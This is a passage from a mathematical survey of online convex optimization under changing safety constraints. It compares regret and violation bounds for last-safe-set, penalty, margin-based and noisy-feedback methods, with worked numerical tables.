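In the moving-limit example, $C_T$ is the total distance the limit moves. In general, $C_T$ can be large even when the learner never needs to move. Supantha and Sinha object that it grows linearly whenever the constraints alternate between two different functions. For instance, if the limits $x\le0.5$ and $x\ge0.4$ alternate, $C_T$ grows by 1.1 per round even though $x=0.45$ is always safe.

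The table below shows four ways an upper limit can move between 0.2 and 0.8 over ten thousand rounds. The last two columns are for a learner that always plays the previous round's limit, and both exclude the first round.

| Pattern | Variation | Hard violation | Largest single excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow drift, up and down every 2,000 rounds | 6 | 3 | 0.0006 |
| Ten jumps | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
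| Daily cycle, up and down every 24 rounds | 500 | 250 | 0.05 |
| A jump in every round | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.6 |

Slow drift and ten jumps give the same totals, but slow drift produces 5,000 tiny excesses while the jumps produce five large ones. For many physical hazards, the five large ones would be much worse.

A limit that drifts at a fixed speed, however slow, has linear variation. Variation is sublinear only if changes become smaller or rarer as the horizon grows. For a real system with a known speed of drift, the average violation per round is probably more useful than the growth rate. In the first row, the learner exceeds the limit by 0.0003 per round on average, and this stays true if the pattern continues forever.

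### Playing on the last safe set

The simplest strategy is to choose an action that would have been safe in the previous round, so that $g_{t-1}(x_t)\le0$. Then

$$g_t(x_t)\le g_t(x_t)-g_{t-1}(x_t)\le\max_{x\in X}|g_t(x)-g_{t-1}(x)|.$$

Adding this up over the run gives a hard violation of at most $GD+C_T$, where $GD$ covers the first round. This holds without assuming convexity or an always-safe action.

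The learner still has to pick one action from the last safe set. It can take a gradient step and project the result onto that set. Write $X_t$ for the safe set of round $t$. With step size $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, the rule is

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{X_t}\big(x_t-\eta\nabla f_t(x_t)\big).$$

Vaze and Sinha's algorithm projects onto the intersection of all past safe sets, while this one forgets every set but the latest. The usual proof for gradient descent still works with one extra term. The comparator's action $u_t$ lies in $X_t$, so the projection never takes the learner further from it. The comparator then moves to $u_{t+1}$, which increases its squared distance from the learner by at most $2D$ times the length of the move. The dynamic regret against any safe sequence with path length $P_T$ is therefore at most

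$$G(D+P_T)\sqrt T.$$

The learner can improve this to order $\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$ by running several copies with different step sizes and mixing their actions. The last safe set is convex, so the mixture still lies inside it and the violation bound $GD+C_T$ still holds.

Taking small steps also helps when the variation is large but the safe sets overlap. Suppose the limits $x\le0.5$ and $x\ge0.4$ alternate and the loss is $-x$. A learner that jumps to the best action in the last safe set plays 1 after every lower-limit round, which exceeds the next round's upper limit by 0.5. Over ten thousand rounds, its hard violation is about 2,500. With a step size of 0.01, the gradient learner moves only from 0.5 to 0.51 before the upper limit returns. Its hard violation is about 50 once it has settled, although the variation is about 11,000.

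This gives the single-copy version a second bound. As before, a projection over a distance $p$ reduces the squared distance to the comparator by at least $p^2$. The gradient steps and the comparator's own moves increase it by at most about $2D^2\sqrt T+2DP_T$ in total. The squared projection distances therefore can't add up to much more than that, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the distances themselves add up to at most order $T^{3/4}+\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$ when $G=D=1$. The best choice of comparator here is the one with the shortest path, so hard violation is of order

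$$T^{3/4}+\sqrt{(1+P_{\min})T}$$

or $1+C_T$, whichever is smaller.

### Two algorithms without common feasibility

Supantha and Sinha's two algorithms also work without an always-safe action, and both have bounds on universal dynamic regret. The rates below leave out constants and a factor of $\log\log T$.

The first algorithm replaces each loss with

$$\hat f_t(x)=f_t(x)+\max(0,g_t(x))+2G\,\mathrm{dist}(x,X_t).$$

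The last term penalizes the distance to the safe set with a fixed weight. As shown earlier, a fixed weight on the violation alone fails when a constraint function is so flat that the loss outweighs the penalty. The distance to the safe set grows at rate 1 however flat the constraint is. Since the loss has slope at most $G$, a weight of $2G$ makes every unsafe action worse than the nearest safe one.

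The proof separates the violation from the rest. Let $\tilde f_t=f_t+2G\,\mathrm{dist}(\cdot,X_t)$. Since a safe comparator has no violation,

$$\mathrm{Violation}_T+\mathrm{Regret}_T(\tilde f)=\mathrm{Regret}_T(\hat f)\le\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}.$$

The violation bound comes from comparing against the best safe action in every round. This action minimizes $\tilde f_t$ over all available actions, so the regret on $\tilde f$ can't be negative. (Negative regret was the main difficulty for the earlier penalty methods.) Hard violation is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1+P^*)T}$. The regret bound comes from comparing against any safe sequence of actions and dropping the violation term. Regret on the original losses is no larger than regret on $\tilde f$, because $\tilde f_t$ equals $f_t$ on safe actions and is larger elsewhere.

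The bound on $\mathrm{Regret}_T(\hat f)$ comes from ADER, an algorithm that Zhang, Lu and Zhou introduced in 2018. It runs many copies of gradient descent, each with a step size suited to a different path length, and gives more weight to the copies that do well. The first algorithm can use the distance to the safe set in place of the original constraint function, so it also handles some non-convex constraint functions, as long as the set of actions that keep the function below each threshold is convex.

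Computing that distance requires a projection onto each new safe set, which can be expensive in high dimensions. The second algorithm avoids this and needs only the violation at the action taken and the slopes there. It uses the quadratic penalty from earlier, $Vf_t(x)+2Q_t\max(0,g_t(x))$, where $Q_t$ is the violation so far and $V$ is of order $\sqrt T$. An exponential penalty usually gives better rates, but with a moving comparator its growth rate $\lambda$ would have to be about $1/\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$, which the learner can't set without knowing the path length. Sarkar and Sinha note that an earlier extension of the exponential method to dynamic regret did require such knowledge. The quadratic penalty needs no such tuning, but the resulting bounds are

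$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\le(1+P_T)\sqrt T\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{Violation}_T\le T^{3/4}+\sqrt{(1+P_{\min})T}.$$

The first algorithm has the better regret bound against any moving comparator. It also has the better violation bound unless the best safe action moves more than about $\sqrt T$ in total. When it does, the second algorithm has the better violation bound if the shortest safe path is much shorter than the best safe action's path, for example when losses change quickly but limits don't.

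The table gives violation bounds over a million rounds, with $G=D=1$ and other constants ignored. In the third case, overlapping limits alternate, but the best safe action stays the same.

| | Slow drift | Slow drift, fast-changing losses | Overlapping limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation $C_T$ | 15 | 15 | 1,000,000 |
| Shortest safe path $P_{\min}$ | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Path of best safe action $P^*$ | 15 | 100,000 | 0 |
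| Last safe set, gradient step | 16 | 16 | 32,600 |
| Supantha and Sinha, with projection | 4,000 | 316,000 | 1,000 |
| Supantha and Sinha, gradients only | 35,600 | 35,600 | 32,600 |

Under slow drift, playing on the last safe set has by far the lowest bound. It also matches the gradient-only algorithm in the third column, so that algorithm's main advantage is that it needs less information and computation. Supantha and Sinha leave open how small regret and violation can be at the same time.

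### Penalty methods with variation bounds

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneously Achieving Sublinear Regret and Constraint Violations for Online Convex Optimization*, had already dropped the strict-feasibility margin and bounded violation in terms of variation. Their algorithm has two settings:

| Setting | Dynamic regret | Terminal violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant weight on constraints | $\max(\sqrt{P^*T},\,C_T)$ | $\max(\sqrt T,\,C_T)$ |
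| Decreasing weight on constraints | $\sqrt{P^*T}$ | $\max(T^{3/4},\,C_T)$ |

Both totals are sublinear whenever $P^*$ and $C_T$ are. The learner doesn't need to know these in advance, because it can compute each round's best safe action after seeing that round's functions. But the guarantee covers only terminal violation. Playing on the last safe set gives a better rate on a stricter measure, bounding hard violation by $GD+C_T$.

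*Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (Wang, Yan and Liu, 2024) achieves hard violation of order $1+C_T$ and dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{(1+P^*)T}$. Violation therefore falls to a constant as the constraints stop changing, whereas the earlier bounds it compares with stay at order $\sqrt T$ or above.

Their learner chooses each action by minimizing an estimate of the loss plus a weight times the previous round's constraint violation. The weight rises after a violation and shrinks by a fraction $1/T$ in every round, but it never falls below $\varepsilon T$ for a small constant $\varepsilon$. The learner can gain at most order $T$ over the whole run by being unsafe, while each unit of violation adds at least $\varepsilon T$ to its objective. It therefore stays almost entirely within the previous round's safe set, violating those constraints by at most a constant in total.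 Changes in the constraints between rounds add at most $C_T$ to the total violation.

In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions, this algorithm had over 40% less hard violation than Guo and colleagues' method, without higher accumulated loss. But the simulation's constraints were redrawn at random every round, so their variation grew linearly with the number of rounds and the theorem can't explain the result.

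### Linear variation

A violation bound that depends only on variation must grow linearly when variation does. A variant of the earlier coin example shows this. Suppose the run is divided into $K$ blocks, and a coin toss at the start of each block sets the constraint to either $x\le1/4$ or $x\ge3/4$ for the whole block. The learner acts before seeing the result, so its expected hard violation is at least 1/4 in the first round of each block and at least $K/4$ over the run. The two constraint functions differ by at most 1, and the constraint changes at about half of the block boundaries, so expected variation is about $K/2$. Every learner's expected violation is therefore at least about half the expected variation. If the coin is tossed every round, both grow linearly with the length of the run.

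This also means that, apart from the constant, nobody can improve on the bound $GD+C_T$ without assuming more about the constraints. Dynamic regret has a similar problem. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues points out that an adversary that sees each action can keep placing the best safe action a fixed distance away, so no algorithm can track it.

The existence of an always-safe action is an extra assumption. When the upper limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 each round, a learner that plays at the previous round's limit violates the constraint by an average of 0.3 per round. A learner that keeps to the lowest limit it has seen has a total violation of at most 1, but gives up an average of 0.3 per round in performance. If the limit changes unpredictably, an operator has to choose between these two kinds of loss.

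If the limit changes predictably, the operator can avoid both. When constraints repeat every $p$ rounds, the learner can choose its action from the safe set of $p$ rounds ago instead of the previous round's. The same one-line proof then bounds violation after the first cycle by the total difference between $g_t$ and $g_{t-p}$, which is 0 if the cycle repeats exactly. In the daily-cycle example, all the violation would come from the first 24 rounds, although the variation keeps growing by 0.05 per round.

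### Restarting after a jump

Restarting helps an algorithm when keeping old limits has become harmful. For example, Vaze and Sinha's projection algorithm has no actions left after the window jumps, and a restart lets it start again from the new window.

Suppose there are $K$ jumps and the constraints stay fixed in between, so that the run has $K+1$ segments. If segment $j$ lasts $L_j$ rounds, the restarted algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{L_j}$ in that segment against the best fixed safe action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these add up to at most

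$$\sum_{j=0}^{K}\sqrt{L_j}\le\sqrt{(K+1)T}.$$

With nine jumps in ten thousand rounds, this is 316, compared with 100 without jumps. Each segment adds at most $GD$ to the hard violation, all in its first round, because the learner knows the safe set from then on.

But a restart can't undo the violation at the jump itself, because the learner finds out about the jump only after acting. The coin example shows that no detection rule can prevent this. Learners can sometimes avoid these violations by keeping a margin, especially if the limits change slowly. A learner that sees the whole constraint function can detect a jump after one round. With less feedback, each round of delay can add as much as $GD$ to the total violation.

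Restarting a penalty method also erases the penalty, as with the doubling trick. This is especially harmful if the new limit is tighter, because the learner loses its penalty just when it needs a higher one.

### Do algorithms gain from detecting the pattern?

*Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a penalty method that checks for all three patterns. It adjusts how fast the penalty changes according to recent drift. When the latest change is more than about three times the recent average, it resets the penalty to zero. If it detects a cycle, it moves the penalty towards its average value at the same point in earlier cycles.

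They state violation bounds of order $\sqrt{T\delta}+T\delta$ when the constraint function changes by at most $\delta$ per round, and $\sqrt{KT}$ when there are $K$ jumps. They present these as improvements on a worst-case rate of $T^{3/4}$, but Sinha and Vaze had already proved a rate of $\sqrt T\log T$ for constraints that change arbitrarily. Ignoring constants, the new bound for jumps improves on that rate only if $K$ is smaller than about $(\log T)^2$, which is 85 at ten thousand rounds.

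The new bounds also require an action that is safe in every round by a fixed margin, and they compare against a single fixed action, so they don't apply when no action is safe throughout. Choosing each action from the last safe set needs neither assumption. Its violation is at most $GD+T\delta$ under drift and $(K+1)GD$ with $K$ jumps. For 20 jumps in ten thousand rounds with $G=D=1$, the violation is at most 21, while $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 447.

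There are also problems with the proofs:

- The regret proof for slow drift ends with a term of order $T^{3/4}$ that is missing from the theorem.
- The violation proof treats the penalty as if it were never smaller than the margin, but the penalty starts at zero and every reset returns it to zero.
- The paper claims that every algorithm must have violation of order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case. In the example meant to prove this, actions lie between −1 and 1 and the limits $x\le1/2$ and $x\ge-1/2$ take turns. A learner that always plays 0 never violates either limit. The losses even push the learner towards the safe side.

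The experiments are better evidence that detecting patterns can help a penalty method. In a synthetic test with 20 temporary budget drops, the new method had a violation of 123, compared with 340 for a similar method with a fixed step size, though its loss was 8% higher. Removing its resets raised violation by 38%. On electricity data, the method detected the 24-hour cycle after 72 rounds and reduced violation from 163 to 77.

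But Liu and colleagues didn't test Sinha and Vaze's algorithm or the strategy of playing on the last safe set. One of their tests uses electricity transformer data, with eight maintenance windows in which the load limit falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The new method's violation was 162.5, compared with 178.1 for the fixed step size. A learner that started at a safe load and then played on the last safe set would have exceeded the limit only in the first round of each window, by at most 0.4, for a total of at most 3.2. Its loss might have been higher, because it would have gained less from unsafe actions.

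## When can every single round be kept safe?

A learner that picks its action from the previous round's safe set breaks a limit only when that limit has just tightened. If the limits can't tighten by more than a known amount per round, the learner can stay that far inside the previous safe set and never break one. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) bounds the regret of learners that do this.

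### A margin as large as the drift

Suppose the constraint function changes by at most $\delta$ from one round to the next, whatever the action. The learner picks an action with $g_{t-1}(x_t)+\delta\le0$. Then

$$g_t(x_t)\le g_{t-1}(x_t)+\delta\le0,$$

so the action is safe. This proof doesn't need convexity, and it uses $\delta$ in only one direction, so limits may loosen as fast as they like. But it does need four things:

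- The learner knows $\delta$ in advance.
- It knows a safe first action, because it hasn't seen any constraint yet.
- It sees the whole function $g_{t-1}$, exactly, after each round. The value at its own action wouldn't tell it which other actions had enough slack.
- Every round has some action with at least $\delta$ to spare.

Hamoud and colleagues require only a positive margin in the last condition, but a margin below $\delta$ is not enough to keep every round safe. Suppose the action must lie in a window of width 0.1 that can shift by 0.06 either way. After a window from 0.40 to 0.50, the next one could start at 0.46 or end at 0.44, and no action is safe in both cases.

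In the moving-limit example, the learner plays $b_{t-1}-\delta$. The best safe action is $b_t$, which is at most $b_{t-1}+\delta$, so the learner gives up at most $2\delta$ per round. With $\delta=0.01$, the total over 1,000 rounds is therefore at most 20. The true maximum is about 11, because the learner gives up $\delta+(b_t-b_{t-1})$ in each round after the first, and the changes in the limit add up to at most 1.

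The size of the margin depends on the largest single change, not on the total variation. Here are three of the earlier patterns, in which the limit moves between 0.2 and 0.8 over ten thousand rounds:

| Pattern | Variation | Violation with no margin | Margin needed | Performance given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow drift | 6 | 3 | 0.0006 | 6 |
| Daily cycle | 500 | 250 | 0.05 | 500 |
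| Ten jumps | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | no action qualifies when the limit is 0.2 |

Slow drift and ten jumps have the same variation, but a margin is cheap for one and impossible for the other.

### What the margin costs

The simpler of Hamoud and colleagues' two algorithms looks at the actions that satisfy $g_{t-1}(x)+\delta\le0$ and picks the one with the lowest loss in the previous round. They compare it with the best safe action in every round. For strongly convex losses, its regret is of order

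$$\sqrt{(V_f+V_g)\,T},$$

where $V_f$ is the total change in the loss functions and $V_g=\delta T$ is the most that the constraints could change in total. If $\delta$ stays constant, $V_g$ is linear in $T$ and so is the bound, at about $\sqrt\delta$ per round.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the paper adds a small quadratic term to each loss, with its curvature chosen to balance the resulting errors. The regret bound is then of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or $V^{1/7}T^{6/7}$ for the second algorithm, where $V=V_f+V_g$.

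These bounds seem too pessimistic for the simpler algorithm. The proof bounds the distance between the learner's action and the best one, then multiplies it by the steepest possible slope. When a strongly convex function changes by a small amount $h$, its minimizer can move by about $\sqrt h$, but only because the function is nearly flat there, so the move changes the function's value by much less than the steepest slope suggests.

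Mixing actions gives a better bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the strict-feasibility margin, at least $\delta$. The best safe action of round $t$ had a constraint value of at most $\delta$ in the previous round, and some other action had a value of at most $-\varepsilon$. Put weight $\theta=2\delta/(\varepsilon+\delta)$ on the second action. By convexity, the mix had a value of at most

$$(1-\theta)\delta-\theta\varepsilon=-\delta,$$

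so the learner could have chosen it. The mix costs at most $\theta GD$ more than the best safe action, and the learner's own choice did at least as well on the previous loss. Allowing for the change in the loss and adding up the rounds gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\le GD+2V_f+\frac{2GD}{\varepsilon+\delta}\,\delta T.$$

This holds for any convex losses, and the cost of drift is now of order $\delta$ per round. The table shows the difference when the losses don't change, ignoring constants:

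| Cost per round | $\delta=0.01$ | $\delta=0.0001$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly convex losses, both algorithms: $\delta^{1/2}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Convex losses, simpler algorithm: $\delta^{1/3}$ | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Convex losses, second algorithm: $\delta^{1/7}$ | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Mixing argument, simpler algorithm: $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Hamoud and colleagues leave lower bounds open, but the moving-limit example shows that no learner can guarantee a loss smaller than order $\delta$ per round. Even if the limit never moves, a learner that knows only that the limit could fall by $\delta$ must stay $\delta$ below it in every round after the first, and so gives up $\delta$ in each of those rounds.

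### Why the faster algorithm needs two step sizes

The simpler algorithm solves a constrained optimization problem in every round, which can take a lot of computation. The second algorithm does this only once, at the start. After that, it gives the constraint a weight $\lambda$ and minimizes $f_{t-1}(x)+\lambda g_{t-1}(x)$ over all available actions. A larger $\lambda$ moves the action further inside the limit.

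After each round, the algorithm checks the action that the current price would have produced under the functions it has just seen. If that action had a safety margin below $\delta$, the price must rise by enough to restore the margin. If the margin was larger, the price can fall, but not so far that the margin disappears. The step size therefore has to be large for increases, in case the price change has its weakest possible effect on the constraint value, and small for decreases, in case it has its strongest.

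To see this in numbers, take the loss $(1-x)^2/2$ in the moving-limit example, so that a price of $\lambda$ leads to the action $1-\lambda$. Let $\delta=0.01$ and suppose the limit never falls below 0.5, which gives a margin of 0.5. Hamoud and colleagues' formulas then give a step size of 32 for raising the price and 1 for lowering it. Suppose the limit has just fallen from 0.80 to 0.79:

| Round | Price | Action | Limit | Shortfall in the margin | Next price |
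| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.79 | −0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.22 |

The limit moves by 0.01, but the action drops by 0.32 for one round before it recovers. A step size of 1 would have been enough here, but the algorithm must also work on problems where the price has a much weaker effect. With a step size of 32 in both directions, the price would fall to 0 after round 2 and the action would jump to 1, which is 0.21 over the limit.

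Reducing the computation also makes the guarantee more sensitive to the margin $\varepsilon$. With linear constraints, the drift term in the second algorithm's bound grows like $\varepsilon^{-5.5}$, so halving the margin multiplies it by about 45. In Hamoud and colleagues' bound for the simpler algorithm, the same change gives a factor of about 1.4.

### Safe sets that only grow

If every safe set contains the one before it, an action that was safe once stays safe. A learner that sees each constraint function in full can then choose any action from the previous round's safe set without a safety margin.

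Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, handle growing sets with less information. After each action, their learner sees only the value and slope of the next round's constraint at that action. They assume the constraint function curves upwards at least as much as one known parabola and at most as much as another. This gives the learner two balls, one inside the next safe set and one that contains it. The learner takes a gradient step within the outer ball to find a target, then moves towards the target as far as the inner ball allows. Because the sets only grow, the learner can always stay safe by repeating its current action.

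Regret against the best safe action in every round is of order $\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$, but the learner has to know the path length $P_T$ to set its step size. The assumption that the constraints never tighten could suit a system that gains permissions as its operators gather evidence that it is safe, but it rules out the kind of drift that causes violations.

### A fixed limit that the learner can't see

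A learner can also stay safe in every round when the limit is unknown but fixed. In an early result, *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2022), the learner starts from a known safe action, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and satisfies linear constraints in every round with high probability. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2025) improved the regret to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*.

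For general convex constraints, the method in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) uses only the constraint's value and slope at the action taken. After each gradient step on the loss, the learner makes a correction named after Boris Polyak's step-size rule. The learner takes the tangent to the constraint function at its last action and moves to the nearest point where the tangent is at most $-\rho$, for a small margin $\rho$. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so this correction never moves the learner farther from any action that satisfies the constraint with $\rho$ to spare.

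A single correction may not move the learner into the set of actions with that margin, but it shrinks the distance to the set by at least a fixed proportion. The next gradient step adds at most $\eta G$ to that distance, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the learner starts inside the set, the distance never exceeds a fixed multiple of $\eta G$, and a small enough $\eta$ keeps the resulting error below $\rho$. Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ are of order $1/\sqrt T$, so regret is of order $\sqrt T$.

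For a fixed limit $b$ in the moving-limit example, the rule is simply

$$x_{t+1}=\min(x_t+\eta,\;b-\rho).$$

Over 10,000 rounds, with $\eta=\rho=0.005$ and a limit of 0.8, a learner that starts at 0 reaches 0.795 after 159 rounds and stays there. Its shortfall from the limit, summed over all rounds, is about 114, while the theorem's bound is 175. If the learner doesn't know a safe starting point, it may break the limit at first, but with half the step size, a corollary of the theorem guarantees safety from round 13 onwards.

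If the constraint is fixed, the margin only has to cover the learner's own steps, so it can shrink as the horizon grows. If the constraint also moves, the margin has to cover that movement as well, however long the run is. Zhang (2026), in *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, tightens the regret bound by 38–43% in experiments but assumes a fixed constraint.

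### Limits that change less and less

Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach (2023), in *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints*, let the constraint in round $t$ change by an amount of order $1/t$. The total change over $T$ rounds can still grow without bound, like $\log T$. A limit on a running average, such as the average use of a shared resource since the start of the run, can change at this rate because each new observation has less influence on the average.

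Their learner has regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the best fixed action in the final safe set, but it isn't safe in every round. The violation in round $t$ can be of order $1/\sqrt t$. Some violation is hard to avoid because the learner gets information only about constraints that it has violated or exactly reached. The constants are also large. With linear constraints and actions within distance 1 of the origin, the bound on the violation is about $265/\sqrt t$ when $G=1$, so the bound takes about seven million rounds to fall to 0.1. In simulated games with 4,000 rounds, the largest violation shrank at the predicted rate.

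They also need a condition on where the safe set may move. Each time the learner violates a constraint, the constraint's slope at the learner's action rules out one side of a line through that action, or of a plane in higher dimensions. Later safe sets must stay on the other side. A safe set that moves back and forth can break this condition, even if it moves very slowly.

### Seeing the limit before acting

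A learner that sees the current limit before it acts needs no margin for drift, because it can project its intended action onto the current safe set even if that set has just jumped. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) bounds dynamic regret for such a learner and allows consecutive safe sets to share no actions.

Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, apply the idea to sensors that share a wireless link. No sensor's latest reading may become older than its deadline. The controller measures the channel before each allocation, calculates which allocations would meet every deadline, and projects onto that set. It never missed a deadline in ten simulated runs, while four other schedulers missed deadlines in 1.65% to 64% of time slots. The guarantee does not hold if no allocation meets every deadline.

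The table compares the main approaches:

| Source | Allowed change | Information | Safety | Regret compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamoud and colleagues | up to $\delta$ per round | whole constraint, after acting | every round | best safe action each round |
| Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024) | safe sets only grow | next constraint's value and slope at the current action | every round | best safe action each round |
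| Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025) | none | value and slope at the action taken | every round | best fixed safe action |
| Kolev and colleagues | order $1/t$ in round $t$ | constraints violated or exactly reached | excess of order $1/\sqrt t$ | best fixed action in the final safe set |
| Zhang and Mo | any, if a safe action remains | current safe set, before acting | every round | best fixed always-safe action |

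### Where could δ come from?

Hamoud and colleagues motivate their assumption with autonomous driving, where the surroundings mostly change continuously. For example, a car's top speed and braking distance limit how fast a gap in traffic can close. But one of their example safety rules is never to run a red light, and a traffic light changes all at once. Drivers can still obey the rule because the yellow light warns them before the light turns red.

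When people set the limits, they can provide the same kind of warning. An operator could promise never to tighten a limit by more than $\delta$ per day, or to announce each change before it takes effect. If the operator announces each change, the system needs no margin, as long as it can switch in time. Neither promise helps if the harm itself changes abruptly, for instance when someone discovers a new way to misuse a system.

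Past data is weaker evidence. If changes come in random order, with no trend, the chance that the next one is larger than all of the previous 1,000 is at most about 0.1%. That risk may be acceptable for some harms, but it doesn't guarantee safety in every round. The order also may not be random, because an opponent may be waiting to make a large change.

Faster feedback reduces the required margin. If a limit can fall by 0.24 per day, a system that learns the limit once a day needs a margin of 0.24, while one that learns it every hour needs 0.01. Delays increase the margin. If the latest constraint the learner has seen is $k$ rounds old, the same proof requires a margin of $k\delta$. An assistant whose incident reports take a week to arrive needs seven times the margin of one whose reports arrive the next day.

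### What happens if δ is wrong?

Let $c_t$ be the largest change in the constraint function between rounds $t-1$ and $t$. If the learner keeps a margin of $\delta$, the one-line proof bounds the violation in round $t$ by $\max(0,c_t-\delta)$, so errors don't carry over to later rounds. In the moving-limit example with $\delta=0.01$, suppose the limit falls once from 0.8 to 0.6. The learner plays 0.79, so the violation is 0.19. It then sees the new limit and plays 0.59, which is safe unless the limit again falls by more than 0.01.

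Slightly underestimating the drift can make unsafe actions much more frequent. If the limit repeatedly rises and falls by 0.012 per round, an action with a margin of 0.01 exceeds the limit by 0.002 every time the limit falls. Over 1,000 rounds, this produces about 500 unsafe actions but a total hard violation of only 1. For a harm that begins as soon as the system crosses a threshold, the number of unsafe actions matters more than the total violation. Zhang and Mo find a similarly sharp boundary when the controller can't carry out its chosen allocation exactly. The margin must be at least the size of the execution error times the constraint's sensitivity to that error, and in their simulations safety breaks down where the margin is smaller.

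Overestimating $\delta$ reduces performance in every round and can leave the learner with no action that meets the tightened constraint. A fallback action that is always safe ensures the learner has a safe choice, but it does not remove the performance loss.

A learner that doesn't know $\delta$ can instead use the largest change it has seen so far as its margin. It then exceeds a limit only when a change is larger than any before it, and by at most the difference between that change and the previous largest. These differences telescope, so the total hard violation after the first round is at most the largest change in the run, however long the run lasts. This requires every round to have an action with that much slack. The method also makes the learner permanently more cautious after a single large change. If the limit falls by 0.2 once and never by more than 0.01 again, the learner gives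 up an extra 0.19 in every later round, or 190 over 1,000 rounds. An operator could lower the margin after a quiet period, but the next large change could then cause another violation.

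## What if safety is measured with noise or only for the action taken?

The margins in the last section work only if the learner finds out exactly how close it came to the limit. It often gets only an estimate, for example when reviewers check only a sample of an assistant's answers. Aggarwal proves that if the learner doesn't know how its readings err, it can't guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear hard violation, even when some action is always safe. It can still control budget violation.

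In Aggarwal's model, the learner receives estimates after each action of the slope of the loss, the slope of the constraint and the constraint value at that action. Each estimate is correct on average, and the error in the constraint value has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$. The constraint value matters most. In the moving-limit example, the constraint $x-b_t$ has slope 1 wherever the limit is, so the learner can only learn about the limit from the value.

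The learner can't feed these readings directly into the earlier penalty methods. Those methods add up the positive parts of the constraint values, and the positive part of a noisy reading is too high on average. If the learner is exactly at the limit and the error is normally distributed with $\sigma=0.1$, the positive part of the reading averages 0.04. Over ten thousand rounds, the learner would record a total violation of about 400 when the true total is zero.

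### A noisy reading or a moving limit?

Aggarwal's proof compares two versions of the moving-limit example. Here they are for $\sigma=0.2$:

| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | always 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7, by a fair coin each round |
| Error in the reading | 0.2 or −0.2, by a fair coin each round | none |
| Reading after action $x$ | $x-0.5\pm0.2$ | $x-0.5\pm0.2$ |
| Best always-safe action | 0.5 | 0.3 |

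The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner's actions do too. The learner can't tell whether its instrument is noisy or the safety limit itself is fluctuating.

In general, let the jumps have size $\theta=\min(\sigma,1/2)$ and let $y=x-1/2$. The learner's regret in case A is $-y$ per round, and its expected excess in case B is half of $\max(0,y-\theta)+\max(0,y+\theta)$. For every $y$,

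$$-y+\max(0,y-\theta)+\max(0,y+\theta)=\max(\theta,|y|)\ge\theta.$$

Adding up the rounds gives

$$\mathbb E_A[\mathrm{Regret}_T]+2\,\mathbb E_B[\mathrm{Violation}_T]\ge\theta T.$$

The larger of the two totals is therefore at least $\theta T/3$, which is at least $\min(\sigma,1)\,T/6$. The table shows what happens over ten thousand rounds if the learner always plays the same action and $\sigma=0.2$:

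| Action | Regret in case A | Expected hard violation in case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.433 | 667 | 667 |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 0 |

A known safe action doesn't help. Action 0 is safe by at least 0.3 in every round of both cases, but its readings are just as ambiguous. As in the earlier coin example, the adversary could replace the coin with a fixed sequence of limits.

This is consistent with the results for exact feedback, where hard violation can stay near $\sqrt T$. A learner that could rely on exact readings would identify the limit of 0.3 within a few rounds and stay there.

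### When the learner knows the noise

Cases A and B have different error distributions, so a learner that knew the distribution would know which case it was in. Aggarwal therefore proves a second bound, for normally distributed errors with a known $\sigma$. The constraint is now $x-1/2+\zeta_t$, where $\zeta_t$ is a random shift. The best always-safe action is 1/2 minus the largest possible shift, and the learner can't infer that maximum from the average reading.

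In the simplest version, $\zeta_t$ is either always 0 or equally likely to be $s$ or $-s$. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so the learner has to detect the slightly larger spread of the readings in the second case. This takes about $(\sigma/s)^4$ rounds. A shift of about $\sigma T^{-1/4}$ can therefore go undetected for the whole run, which forces regret or hard violation of order $\sigma T^{3/4}$.

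Two distributions are even harder to tell apart if they also agree on the averages of $\zeta^2$, $\zeta^3$ and so on. If the first $2\nu-1$ of these averages match, the bound is of order $\sigma T^{1-1/(4\nu)}$ for fixed $\nu$. Letting $\nu$ grow with $T$ gives

$$\min(\sigma,1)\,T\left(\frac{\log\log T}{\log T}\right)^2.$$

So no algorithm can keep both totals at order $T^{0.99}$, for example, but the constants are small enough that this matters only in very long runs. With $\sigma=1$, Aggarwal's formula gives about 220 over a million rounds and exceeds $\sqrt T$ only after about 40 million rounds.

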